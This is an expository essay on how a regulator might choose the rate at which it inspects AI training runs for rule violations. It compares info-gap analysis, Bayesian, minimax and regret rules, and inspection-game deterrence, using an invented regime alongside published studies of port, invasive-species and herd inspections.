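A regulator who will tolerate a loss of $5 million per run should inspect about nine runs a year, at a cost of $19 million. Losses then stay within the limit as long as developers commit no more than about one violation every 27 months. With no inspections, the limit would still hold at a violation rate of 1 percent, so the nine inspections raise the tolerable rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The regulator is relying on developers being honest and gets little protection from inspections if they aren't. More inspections would make things worse, because at *q* = 0.5 they cost half of the tolerable loss.

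With a limit of $10 million, twenty inspections withstand one violation a year. The exact number matters little, because any inspection rate between 25 and 75 percent withstands a violation rate of at least 2.19 percent. But inspecting all 40 runs would cost $400 million, the whole tolerable loss, so a single violation would exceed the limit.

Under the $15 million limit, the regulator inspects everything, spends two-thirds of the limit on inspections, and can tolerate two violations a year. Of the three programmes, this is the only one whose record could soon show whether evasion is below the level it can withstand. The last column of the table uses the 95 percent confidence level and 0.8 detection probability from the earlier calculation for clean records. Under the $5 million limit, the regulator would need about 38 years of nine clean inspections a year to establish that the evasion rate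 is below 1.1 percent, the level that programme can withstand.

### Containers, ships and fewer inspections

The agricultural economists Moffitt, Stranlund and Field applied info-gap analysis to inspections in *Inspections to Avert Terrorism* (2005). They considered a port that inspects a sample of shipping containers for a terrorist weapon without knowing the probability that there is one. Inspecting more always lowers the risk of a successful attack, but they showed that it may not increase robustness, because inspections cost money and the port's requirement is for expected utility after those costs.

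The follow-up study is easier to check because it gives all its figures. Moffitt, Stranlund and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Inspection for Invasive Species with a Limited Budget*, imagined a port that receives 1,000 vessels a year, one of which carries an invasive species with probability *p*. The port knows nothing about *p*, and the loss is $100 million if the species gets through. Complete inspection of *n* vessels costs *c*(*n*) = 1,000 + 100*n*² − 100*n* dollars, so each inspection costs more than the one before. The security budget of $5 million pays for 224 inspections, but the study finds that inspecting only 68 vessels is more robust. Moffitt (2005), in a talk of the same title, summed up this result as "Less may be more." With 68 inspections, the port meets its requirement for any *p* up to 0.521. The study doesn't report the limit for 224 inspections, but its formula gives 0.434.

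The result depends heavily on how Moffitt and colleagues define the requirement. The port wants at most a 5 percent chance of failure. If an invasive species were certain to arrive, it would have to inspect 950 vessels to achieve this, at a cost of $90.2 million. Moffitt and colleagues take that expensive programme as their benchmark, although the port could never afford it. A smaller programme passes if every risk-averse decision maker would prefer it to spending $90.2 million and facing a 5 percent chance of failure. They test this with second-degree stochastic dominance, a way of comparing two gambles that works without knowing exactly how risk-averse the decision maker is. For a loss *L*, the test reduces to

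*p*(1 − *n*/1,000) × (*L* + *c*(*n*) − *c*(950)) ≤ 0.05*L*.

A port that inspects almost nothing spends about $90 million less than the benchmark, a port that pays for 950 inspections and has no failure. If the species gets through and costs $100 million, the first port ends up only about $10 million worse off than the benchmark. Each inspection reduces its initial saving and so widens this gap. Going from no inspections to 224 lowers the chance of missing an infested vessel by 22 percent, but it raises the gap from $9.8 million to $14.8 million, or by 51 percent. The first few dozen inspections are cheap enough to increase robustness, which then falls until about 625 vessels. Robustness rises again only at inspection levels beyond the port's budget, and it passes its earlier peak at about 900 vessels.

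By the same formula, a port that inspects no vessels meets the requirement up to *p* = 0.508, almost as high as with 68 inspections and higher than with 224. If the port instead required only that the chance of failure stay below 5 percent, whatever the cost, 224 inspections would be more robust than 68, meeting the requirement up to *p* = 0.064 rather than 0.054. The benchmark therefore accounts for the very high values of *p* in the study and for much of the advantage of inspecting less.

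The study also misstates the cost of 68 inspections, giving it as about $5 million in one place and about half the budget in another. Its cost formula gives $456,600, or 9 percent of the budget, and $5 million is the cost of 224 inspections. The formula also puts the peak at 54 vessels instead of 68, although the *p* they withstand differs by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Under the study's requirement, 68 inspections are still more robust than 224, and the correct price makes the smaller programme look better.

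Fewer inspections can also be more robust without the expensive benchmark, as long as inspection costs count towards the loss. *Robust detection protocols for uncertain introductions of invasive species* (Moffitt, Stranlund and Osteen, 2008) requires the expected loss plus the cost of inspections to stay below a critical value, as in the invented regime. For the port with 1,000 vessels, 52 inspections is the most robust choice when the critical value is $10 million. The port would use its whole budget only if it could tolerate a loss of about $40 million.

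The conclusion changes if the money is already committed. Stranlund and Field (2006), in *On the Production of Homeland Security Under True Uncertainty*, divide a fixed budget between defending the routes an attacker might use and limiting the damage from a successful attack, without counting the budget as part of the loss. Each additional defended route then increases what they call immunity, the highest probability of attack at which the expected loss stays acceptable, and each adds more than the last. An AI inspectorate that cannot return unspent funds or use them elsewhere is in the same position, so it has no reason to stop at the number of inspections that looks most robust when costs are counted.

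### When failure costs far more than inspection

Moffitt and colleagues state that their approach can improve on simply spending the budget only if a failure doesn't cost vastly more than near-complete inspection. In their example the two costs are similar, at $100 million for a failure and $90.2 million for the 950 inspections. With the same cost formula, spending the whole budget becomes the most robust choice once a failure costs more than about $120 million.

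This is a difficulty in the case that motivated the 2005 study. Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2014) cite an estimate that a nuclear device detonated in a port could cause losses of $55 billion to $220 billion. The lower figure is about 600 times the cost of near-complete inspection in the ship example. If containers had similar inspection costs, the port should inspect as many as its budget allowed, with or without info-gap analysis.

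Catastrophic AI risks probably fall in the same category. Inspecting every run in the invented regime costs $400 million a year, and a serious accident or attack involving a frontier model could cost many times that. A regulator worried mainly about such events cannot use the result for ships to justify a low inspection rate.

Suppose an undetected violation in the invented regime caused $50 billion in harm instead of $500 million. This multiplies the denominator of *R*(*q*) by 100 at every inspection rate, so it does not change which rate is most robust. With a tolerable loss of $10 million per run, that rate is still 50 percent, but it now withstands an evasion rate of only 0.025 percent, or one violation in a hundred years. To withstand 2.5 percent, the regulator would have to inspect every run and tolerate an expected loss of $10.4 billion a year. Even inspecting every run misses a fifth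 of violations at *d* = 0.8, so inspection can reduce the expected harm by at most 80 percent. Better detection and safeguards that limit the damage could reduce the harm further.

### Starting from a poor estimate

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap analysis for years because it measures robustness outward from an estimate. He argues in *A Guided Tour of Info-Gap's Robustness Analysis* (2009) that when uncertainty is severe, the estimate is a wild guess and the true value could be anywhere, so he sees no reason to judge a decision by how it performs near the estimate. The analysis stops at the first value where the loss becomes intolerable and ignores everything further out, which Sniedovich calls "No Man's Land". He made a similar case in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), published in *Risk Analysis*, against using any local measure of robustness for severe uncertainty.

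In one of his examples, an unknown quantity could lie anywhere between −7 and 7, and the estimate is 3. One decision meets the requirement everywhere near the estimate but fails over long stretches elsewhere. Another fails only in two small intervals. Info-gap analysis ranks the second decision as less robust because one of those intervals is close to 3. The ranking stays the same if the range extends to infinity in both directions.

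The example depends on a loss that rises and falls as the unknown quantity changes. In the invented regime, the loss only rises with the evasion rate, so an inspection rate that keeps the loss tolerable at 2.5 percent evasion also does so at every lower evasion rate, and fails at every higher one. The most robust inspection rate is therefore the same whether the inspector estimates evasion at 0.1 percent or 1 percent, and the analysis overlooks no tolerable evasion rates farther from the estimate. In *Review # 30* (2011), Sniedovich calls this kind of problem degenerate and considers the estimate and the sets around it a pointless complication. He is right about the choice of *q*, since the inspector can maximise *R*(*q*) without any estimate. The steadily rising loss answers the objection in this simple case, but it also means that info-gap theory adds little here.

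The objection becomes serious once the detection probability is uncertain as well, which it is for real inspections. Suppose the inspector's estimates of *r* and *d* could both be wrong by the same percentage, *h*. In the worst case evasion is higher than expected and detection is lower, so the loss is

10*q*² + 500*r*(1 + *h*)(1 − *d*(1 − *h*)*q*).

Suppose the tolerable loss is $10 million per run and the estimated *d* is 0.8. If the inspector estimates evasion at 2 percent, the most robust inspection rate is 39 percent, which keeps the loss tolerable for errors of up to 15 percent in the estimates. If the inspector estimates evasion at 1 percent, the most robust rate is zero. Without inspections, the loss stays tolerable even if evasion is twice the estimate and inspectors would have detected nothing, an error of 100 percent. Inspecting 39 percent of runs would keep it tolerable only for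 errors of up to about 80 percent. The inspector would therefore inspect 39 percent of runs or none depending on whether the estimate is 2 or 1 percent, and twenty years of records might not show which is right.

Sniedovich would judge each decision over the whole range of possible values. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he points out that Moffitt and colleagues had come close to doing this in their papers on containers and border inspections, where they measured the size of the set of acceptable cases instead of the distance from an estimate. He objected, among other things, that they called this info-gap analysis and did not tell readers it was a version of an older worst-case rule. For the invented regime, an inspector could give every combination of *r* and *d* between 0 and 1 equal weight and choose the inspection rate that makes the largest share of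 them tolerable. That rate is 31 percent, and finding it requires no estimates. But equal weighting gives a detection probability of 5 percent as much weight as one of 80 percent, which ignores whatever inspectors have learned from planted violations. Inspecting at that rate also makes little difference by this measure, since 2.2 percent of the combinations are tolerable with it and 2.0 percent are tolerable with no inspections.

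Defenders of info-gap analysis can reply that it never promises that the truth lies near the estimate. Ben-Gad and colleagues present it as a way to combine what policymakers know with a stated requirement when nobody can measure the error. In that use, a robustness of 15 percent means the programme depends on a good estimate, and the inspector should get a better one before relying on the result. The reply is reasonable for comparing programmes when the estimates rest on some evidence, but it does not help an inspector whose estimate of evasion has no basis, because the ranking of programmes then rests on a guess.

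### Choosing the tolerable loss

In the invented regime, the most robust inspection rate increases from 22 to 100 percent as the tolerable loss rises from $5 million to $15 million per run, with everything else held fixed. The solution for *q* depends on the tolerable loss, the cost of inspections and the detection probability, but not on the evasion rate or the harm from a violation. For a given inspection cost and detection probability, the regulator's choice of tolerable loss therefore determines the inspection rate.

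The choice also amounts to an assumption about evasion. If the regulator knew the evasion rate *r*, the cheapest inspection rate *q* would be 20*r*, up to a maximum of 1. The most robust inspection rate satisfies the same equation at the highest evasion rate it can withstand. Tolerating $10 million per run therefore leads to the same twenty inspections as planning for an evasion rate of 2.5 percent. This result fits Sniedovich's argument in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* that the method is a special case of the older worst-case rules.

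Ben-Gad and colleagues accept that the limit may itself be uncertain, and do not require the policymaker to fix it in advance. They suggest that the policymaker could instead work out which limit a proposed allocation can reliably meet. Stranlund and Field likewise treat the acceptable loss as one side of a trade-off. With fixed resources, society can be immune to a wider range of threats only by accepting a higher expected loss, and it has to decide which combination it prefers. On this view, the method gives elected officials a set of options to choose from.

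A menu is often enough to choose between two programmes. In the invented regime, ten inspections a year are more robust than twenty if the tolerable loss is below $8.1 million per run, or $325 million a year, and less robust if it is above. The two curves cross at an evasion rate of 1.875 percent, the break-even point found earlier. A legislature that could not agree on an exact limit might still agree on whether $325 million a year is too much to lose, which would probably be easier than agreeing on how many developers cheat.

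For harms such as a stolen model or a disabled safeguard, though, a dollar limit may be as much of a guess as the evasion rate. Leaving the limit open until the curves are calculated also lets a regulator pick one that justifies the number of inspections it already wanted, and lets a developer lobby for one that justifies fewer. Publishing the limit first would prevent this, but the regulator would then have to defend a figure for acceptable harm in public.

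## How Bayesian, worst-case and regret rules choose the rate

A regulator that doesn't want to name a tolerable loss can use Bayesian decision theory, which needs a probability distribution for the evasion rate, or the minimax and minimax regret rules, which need only the highest evasion rate the regulator considers possible. The calculations below use the same loss per declared run, ℓ(*q*, *r*) = 10*q*² + 500*r*(1 − 0.8*q*) million dollars, and still assume that developers ignore the inspection rate.

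### Minimising the expected loss

A Bayesian regulator starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible evasion rates before any inspection results arrive. It then picks the inspection rate with the lowest expected loss. The loss is linear in *r*, so averaging over the prior simply replaces *r* with its mean, E[*r*]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

20*q* − 400E[*r*] = 0, so *q* = 20E[*r*],

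up to a maximum of 1. A regulator that expects 2.5 percent of runs to break the rule therefore inspects half of them.

The spread of the prior makes no difference in the first year. A regulator that is certain of 2.5 percent and one that considers 0 and 5 percent equally likely both inspect twenty runs. But the spread determines how much the regulator revises its estimate after seeing the results. Suppose two regulators expect 2.5 percent, one as if it had seen one violation in 40 runs and the other as if it had seen ten in 400. After twenty clean inspections at *d* = 0.8, the first expects about 1.8 percent and cuts its inspections to 14 runs, while the second expects 2.4 percent and inspects 19. The inspection record isn't enough to determine which regulator started with the better prior.

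### The worst case and the largest regret

The minimax rule picks the inspection rate with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose evasion could be anywhere from 0 to *h*, where *h* now means the top of the range rather than a distance from an estimate. The loss rises with evasion, so the worst case is always *r* = *h*. Minimising 10*q*² + 500*h*(1 − 0.8*q*) gives *q* = 20*h*. If evasion could reach 5 percent, the regulator inspects every run, as it would if it knew the rate was 5 percent.

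The minimax regret rule compares each choice with the best one in hindsight, an idea that *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) traces to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. If the evasion rate turns out to be *r*, the best inspection rate would have been 20*r*, up to an evasion rate of 5 percent. The regret is the extra loss from having chosen *q* instead:

ℓ(*q*, *r*) − ℓ(20*r*, *r*) = 10(*q* − 20*r*)².

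The regret is largest at one end of the range. If nobody evades, it is 10*q*², the whole cost of the inspections. If the evasion rate is *h*, it is 10(20*h* − *q*)². Inspecting more runs raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens when *q* = 20*h* − *q*, or *q* = 10*h*. If *h* is 5 percent, the regulator inspects half the runs.

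| Inspection rate | Yearly loss if nobody evades | Yearly loss at 5 percent evasion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $700 million | $100 million |
| 100% | $400 million | $600 million | $400 million |

Going from twenty inspections to forty saves $100 million if evasion is 5 percent and wastes $300 million if there is none. Only the saving affects the minimax choice, because that rule depends only on the worst case. Minimax regret depends on both amounts, and because the cost is quadratic, its choice is exactly halfway between the best choices for the two cases. A Bayesian who considers every rate from 0 to *h* equally likely would also choose 10*h*, since the mean of that prior is *h*/2.

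Economists who model climate policy have found the same gap. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes worst-case decisions as often too conservative and regret-based ones as less so. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret and explains regret with the question "how much better could we have done?"

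In the inspection example, though, minimax regret gives a moderate inspection rate only while the bound on the evasion rate, *h*, is low. Above 5 percent evasion, the best choice in hindsight is to inspect every run, and the solution becomes *q* = 1 − 1/(40*h*). After one year with ten clean inspections, the regulator still couldn't rule out an evasion rate of 27.5 percent. With that as the bound, it would inspect 36 runs. With no bound (*h* = 100 percent), it would inspect 39.

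### Testing a herd of 250 animals

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2012) compares Bayesian, info-gap and worst-case methods on one inspection problem. It adapts the invasive-species model of Moffitt, Stranlund and Osteen to a herd of 250 imported animals, of which officials test *m*. The test detects a diseased animal with probability 0.9999 and clears a healthy one with probability 0.999. Testing all 250 would still raise a false alarm in 22 percent of healthy herds. Troffaes and Gosling concede that most real tests are less accurate.

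Testing *m* animals costs 1,000(*m* − 1)² units, or 81,000 for ten animals. If any test is positive, officials destroy the herd, which costs 100,000. An undetected disease costs 10 million. Each animal has the same unknown probability of being infected, independently of the others. Troffaes and Gosling treat independence as the worst case, because if one sick animal infected the whole herd at once, a single test would be enough to detect the disease.

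The Bayesian analysis uses four priors from the Beta family, a flexible set of distributions for an unknown probability. All four have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

| Mean infection rate | Animals to test | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2 | 0.316 million |
| 0.04% | 3 | 0.738 million |
| 0.08% | 6 | 1.567 million |
| 0.16% | 10 | 3.002 million |

For the info-gap analysis, the study let the infection rate range upward from zero and found the most robust number of tests for each of eight tolerable losses. It then took the highest infection rate each programme could withstand and looked for choices that were undominated between zero and that rate, meaning that no alternative had a lower expected loss under every probability distribution on that range.

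| Tolerable loss | Most robust number of tests | Withstands infection up to | Undominated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.0207% | 1 to 2 |
| 1.0 million | 4 | 0.0426% | 1 to 4 |
| 1.5 million | 5 | 0.0661% | 1 to 5 |
| 2.0 million | 6 | 0.0912% | 1 to 6 |
| 2.5 million | 8 | 0.1184% | 1 to 8 |
| 3.0 million | 10 | 0.1479% | 1 to 10 |
| 3.5 million | 11 | 0.1803% | 1 to 11 |
| 4.0 million | 13 | 0.2163% | 1 to 13 |

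A tolerable loss of 3 million and the prior with a mean of 0.16 percent both lead to ten tests. Troffaes and Gosling don't find this very surprising, since the two analyses assume a similar degree of uncertainty. The agreement is weak evidence for either method, because the number of tests hardly affects the expected loss. At an infection rate of 0.1479 percent, the expected loss under their formula falls from about 3.09 million with no tests to 3.00 million with ten. Most infected herds at that rate contain one sick animal, and ten tests detect it only 4 percent of the time.

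The undominated set always runs from one test to the info-gap choice. It excludes zero tests only because of a quirk in the cost formula, which assigns a cost of 1,000 to no tests and zero to one test. In the invented regime, if the evasion rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.5 percent, every inspection rate from 0 to 50 percent is undominated, because each is the best choice for some evasion rate in that range. Removing dominated options is uncontroversial, but here it only rules out inspecting more than twenty runs. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls choosing among undominated actions the fundamentally hard part of decisions under uncertainty.

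### When info-gap and worst-case choices coincide

Troffaes and Gosling proved that the match between the info-gap choice and the top of the undominated set was no coincidence. Their theorem concerns the Γ-minimax rule, a version of minimax that uses a set of probability distributions and picks the option whose highest expected loss under any of them is smallest. The set grows with the horizon *h*. For an inspection rate *q*, let *P̄*ₕ(*q*) be the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, and let

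*L**(*h*) = min over *q* of *P̄*ₕ(*q*)

be the best worst case the regulator can achieve. If

*L**(*h*) = *K* and ∂₊*L**(*h*) > 0,

then the most robust inspection rates at tolerable loss *K* are exactly the Γ-minimax rates at horizon *h*. In words, the tolerable loss must equal the best achievable worst case, and that worst case must start to get worse as soon as the horizon widens (∂₊ is the slope just above *h*).

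The equality can fail when losses jump. Suppose that at horizon *h*, option A has a worst-case loss of *h* and option B a loss of *h* + 1. Past a horizon of 1, these jump to *h* + 3 and *h* + 4. With a tolerable loss of 3, both options fail just past 1, so info-gap analysis rates them equal even though A is better at every horizon. The slope condition fails when losses stay flat. Suppose A causes no loss up to a horizon of 1 and B none up to 2, with losses rising steadily after that. At a horizon of 1, the worst-case rule rates them equal, while info-gap analysis with a tolerable loss of zero picks B. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would side with the worst-case rule in the first case and with info-gap analysis in the second.

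The invented regime has neither jumps nor flat stretches. For a range from 0 to *h*, with *h* no higher than 5 percent, its best worst case is

*L**(*h*) = 500*h* − 4,000*h*².

At *h* = 2.5 percent, this equals 12.5 − 2.5, or $10 million per run, and the slope is 300. Because both conditions hold, a tolerable loss of $10 million leads to inspecting half the runs, as does a bound of 2.5 percent.

### Whether info-gap analysis is maximin under another name

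Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, is the minimax rule stated for rewards instead of losses. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) proved that info-gap analysis is an instance of maximin. In his proof, the decision maker chooses both an inspection rate and a horizon. An opponent, called Nature, then picks the most damaging evasion rate within that horizon. The decision maker's reward is the size of the horizon if the loss is still tolerable, and zero if it isn't. The pair with the largest guaranteed reward contains the most robust inspection rate.

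Sniedovich's proof is sound and doesn't need the conditions in Troffaes and Gosling's theorem, because it changes the reward from money to the size of the horizon. Troffaes and Gosling keep the original loss, so their version is more useful to a regulator, who wants to know whether a worst-case calculation in dollars would give the same number of inspections.

Ben-Haim (2010) replied that the two methods can't be identical because they sometimes lead to different decisions. Suppose a regulator believes evasion could reach 5 percent and will tolerate a loss of $10 million per run. Under minimax, it would inspect everything, with a worst-case loss of $15 million. Under info-gap analysis, it would inspect half, which keeps the loss tolerable up to 2.5 percent evasion but allows it to reach $17.5 million at 5 percent. The theorem doesn't apply here because the lowest achievable worst-case loss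 at 5 percent evasion is $15 million, not the tolerable $10 million. Ben-Haim would still inspect half, because that meets the regulator's requirement over a wider range of evasion rates than inspecting everything, which meets it only if nobody evades.

He also cites "proxy theorems", which show that under certain conditions a more robust decision is more likely to succeed. The invented regime satisfies such a condition, because the expected loss stays within $10 million exactly when evasion is at or below the highest rate the programme can withstand. An inspection rate of 50 percent therefore has at least as good a chance of meeting the limit as any other rate, whatever the true probabilities are.

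Ben-Haim also argues, less convincingly, that info-gap analysis has no worst case because its sets of possible values usually grow without limit. Sniedovich answers in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that the only outcomes that matter in the analysis are meeting a requirement and failing to meet it, so failure is the worst case. He adds that a maximin model doesn't need a horizon fixed in advance, since the decision maker can choose it, as in his proof.

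Sniedovich is right that info-gap analysis isn't a radically new theory. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe info-gap choices as maximin choices by assuming a suitable horizon. But Ben-Haim is right that a regulator with its own views on both the bound and the tolerable loss may have to choose between two programmes. If $10 million per run is a real limit, such as the size of a compensation fund, and all losses beyond it are equally unacceptable, inspecting half the runs makes sense. If each further million matters as much as the last, a regulator worried about 5 percent evasion should inspect every run. The equivalence with maximin also doesn't extend to every method built on a "good enough" requirement. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs a problem where such a model has only one solution, and that solution is not the worst-case choice at any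 level of uncertainty.

### Robust satisficing as a norm

To satisfice is to accept a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice under severe uncertainty. As in info-gap analysis, the decision maker picks the option that gives a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine this standard as analysts at the research organisation RAND use it for long-term policy. They exclude info-gap analysis, but several of their points apply to it.

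One rule is to choose the policy that is satisfactory in the widest range of circumstances, because the best policy under one guessed probability distribution may be disastrous under others that the evidence also allows. Mogensen and Thorstad are sympathetic to this motive. Their main worry is that an analyst has to measure sets of circumstances to decide which range is widest, and such a measure looks much like a probability distribution. The analyst would then be relying on the kind of probabilities that severe uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They consider this objection hardest to escape when the analyst counts possible states of the world, because exactly one of them is true.

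The objection doesn't matter in the simplest version of the invented regime. Inspecting half the runs withstands every evasion rate up to 2.5 percent, and inspecting a quarter withstands every rate up to 2.34 percent. The first range contains the second, so the regulator can compare them without measuring either. Once the detection probability is also uncertain, each programme can withstand some combinations of evasion rate and detection probability that the other can't, and the regulator has to decide how much weight to give each combination.

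Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should seek a satisfactory outcome instead of the best one, and answer with an analogy in which each probability distribution is a voter. If voters name only their favourite policy, similar policies split the vote. A carbon tax with 40 percent support loses to a mix of taxes and subsidies with 60 percent, but wins if the ballot lists two versions of the mix and each gets 30 percent. If voters instead approve every policy that meets a fixed standard, listing a second version of the mix does not split its support.

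They also prefer a fixed threshold to a regret rule, which RAND's analysts commonly use, because regret depends on the other options available. Suppose a legislature will consider only ten or 31 inspections a year and evasion could reach 5 percent. The largest regret is $205 million for ten and $215 million for 31, so the legislature chooses ten. If someone adds the option of inspecting all 40 runs, the largest regret for ten rises to $225 million and the legislature switches to 31, even though it does not choose the added option. A regulator can mostly avoid this by comparing every number from 0 to 40 from the start.

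RAND's analysts defend regret by saying that officials want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish". Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that a rule's ranking of two options not depend on which other options are listed. They add that a catastrophe is bad by a fixed standard, even if nobody could have prevented it. They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing. It has no track record on long-term policies, it needs an extra rule against dominated options, and a voting method that needs no threshold might do better than approval voting.

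### What the regulator has to defend

| Rule | What the regulator supplies | Inspection rate in the invented regime | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Mean of the prior, E[*r*] | 20E[*r*] | 2.5% gives 50% |
| Minimax | Highest possible evasion rate, *h* | 20*h* | 5% gives 100% |
| Minimax regret | Highest possible evasion rate, *h* | 10*h*, for *h* up to 5% | 5% gives 50% |
| Info-gap analysis | Tolerable loss per run, *K* | (2.5 − √(6.25 − 0.4*K*)) / 2 | $10 million gives 50% |

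A prior is hard to defend when inspections begin, because the regulator has no data to support the prior's mean. It becomes easier to defend as inspections accumulate and the regulator can show how each result changed the forecast. Setting a tolerable loss requires no evidence about developers, but officials must say how much harm they would accept. Minimax requires only a bound, but companies could fairly complain that it ignores the cost of inspecting an honest industry.

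Minimax regret is probably the easiest of the four rules to explain in public. With a 5 percent bound on the evasion rate, the regulator can tell companies that it will waste at most $100 million a year on inspections, and tell everyone else that too few inspections will cost them at most $100 million more than the best programme would have. The rule's weak point is the bound, which the regulator should take from the inspection record rather than assume. With no record, it would inspect 39 runs in the first year. If no inspection found evasion, the 95 percent upper limit on the evasion rate would fall each year, and the rule would reduce the programme to about 30 runs in the second year, 22 in the third and 16 in the fourth. That schedule is safe only if developers don't start evading as inspections become rarer.

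## Choosing the rate when developers respond to it

An opportunistic developer breaks the rule only when it expects to profit, and its expected profit depends on how often inspectors check. The evasion rate then changes with the inspection rate, so the regulator can no longer treat *r* as fixed.

### The deterrence threshold

Let *G* be the developer's gain from an undetected violation and *F* the penalty for a detected one. Inspectors catch a given violation with probability *dq*. A developer that they catch loses the gain and pays the penalty, so the average profit from a violation is

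*G*(1 − *dq*) − *Fdq* = *G* − *dq*(*G* + *F*).

A compliant developer gains and loses nothing. Breaking the rule therefore stops paying when the inspection rate reaches

*q*\* = *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)),

which is the deterrence threshold. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the same formula for a general inspector and a general offender. In the invented regime *G* is $50 million, *F* is $150 million and *d* is 0.8, so the threshold is 50/160, or 31.25 percent. With 40 runs a year, that falls between 12 and 13 inspections.

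Suppose opportunistic developers conduct a quarter of the runs, and break the rule in all ten of them whenever it pays.

| Inspection rate | Average profit from a violation | Opportunistic developers | Inspector's loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.9% | $14.9 million | Evade | $104 million |
| 30% (12 runs) | $2 million | Evade | $96 million |
| 32.5% (13 runs) | −$2 million | Comply | $1.1 million |
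| 50% (20 runs) | −$30 million | Comply | $2.5 million |
| 100% (40 runs) | −$110 million | Comply | $10 million |

The first row shows the inspection rate that info-gap analysis recommended, rounded to 22 percent, for a regulator who would tolerate a loss of $5 million per run. At that rate every opportunistic developer finds evasion profitable, so the evasion rate is 25 percent and the loss is about twenty times the limit. The most robust rate reaches the threshold only if the regulator tolerates a loss of at least $6.8 million per run. With a lower limit, the regulator inspects too rarely to reach the threshold and loses far more as a result.

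Going from 12 inspections to 13 adds about $6 million to the yearly cost and prevents about $3.8 billion in losses. Losses fall this sharply because every opportunistic developer in the example has the same gain, whereas real gains differ and are mostly unknown. The threshold is also sensitive to the assumptions. It rises to 36 percent if the gain is $60 million, and to 42 percent if either *d* is 0.6 or developers keep their gain even when caught. Thirteen inspections would be too few in any of these cases. Twenty would cost an extra $58 million a year and deter any gain up to $100 million, which gives some protection against errors in the estimate.

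### Why an opponent differs from the weather

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) called the mistake of treating an opponent as a chance event the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by looking up the chance of rain, because rain doesn't depend on who goes out. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting police the same way. The police prefer to patrol where people speed and to save the effort where they don't, so that chance depends on what drivers do.

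Tsebelis reads the sure-thing principle, an axiom of expected utility theory, as requiring the possible states of the world to be independent of the decision maker's acts. When they aren't, it is wrong to use a single probability for "police" or "violation". He was criticizing the economic theory of crime associated with Gary Becker, which concludes that higher penalties reduce offending.

Tsebelis's driver misjudges the police by treating their behavior as a fixed probability. An inspector who plugs a fixed *r* into a loss formula makes the same mistake about developers who choose to break the rules. The fixed-rate methods still apply to accidental violations, because a team that forgets a required safety test probably forgets it about as often whatever the inspection rate.

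### When neither side can commit

Suppose the inspector and the developers choose at the same time, each guessing what the other will do. No pair of definite choices is stable. If nobody evades, the inspector saves money by inspecting nothing. Without inspections, each violation earns the developer $50 million, so all the opportunistic developers evade. If a quarter of runs break the rule, the inspector's cheapest response is to inspect every run. Evading then loses a developer $110 million on average, so developers comply and the inspector can stop inspecting.

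Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its own behavior alone. Here that requires two conditions:

- Developers must be indifferent between evading and complying, or they would all do the same thing. This fixes the inspection rate at the threshold, 31.25 percent.
- The inspector must have no cheaper rate to switch to. For a given evasion rate the cheapest inspection rate is 20*r*, so *r* = 0.3125/20, or about 1.6 percent.

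With ten opportunistic runs a year, each one breaks the rule with a probability of 6.25 percent, which makes five violations every eight years. The inspector's loss is

10 × 0.3125² + 500 × 0.015625 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3125) = 0.98 + 5.86,

or about $6.8 million per run. That is $273 million a year, of which $39 million pays for inspections and the rest is harm from violations that inspectors miss. Developers get nothing out of this harm on average, because at the threshold the expected penalty cancels the expected gain.

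Tsebelis gives two reasons why players who are indifferent between their options, as developers are here, might still choose them in the equilibrium proportions. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the other can't observe, every player can have a definite preference while the overall frequencies are close to the equilibrium. He also argues that players who switch to whichever option has worked better can support the same result without elaborate calculation.

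### Announcing the rate in advance

The inspector can do much better by first announcing a rate it is bound to follow. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and the mathematician Michael Maschler introduced it to inspection problems in the 1960s. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) consider it a natural fit for such problems. The inspector reveals only the rate and still picks the runs at random, so a developer knows its chance of being inspected but not which runs the inspector will choose.

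If the inspector commits to a rate just above 31.25 percent, each violation loses the developer a little money on average, so every opportunistic developer complies. The loss falls to the cost of the inspections, about $1 million per run. This is about a seventh of the loss in the simultaneous game, though the inspector inspects almost exactly as often. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same pattern when an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over time. An inspector who can commit uses the same randomised schedule as one who can't, but the other side acts legally for as long as inspections remain.

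In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) extend the argument to inspections that can raise false alarms. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies if the inspector announces plausible procedures beforehand. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* supports this with the observation that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. That observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simultaneous game also predicts compliance in 98.4 percent of runs in the invented regime, and an inspector would need decades of data to distinguish that rate from 100 percent.

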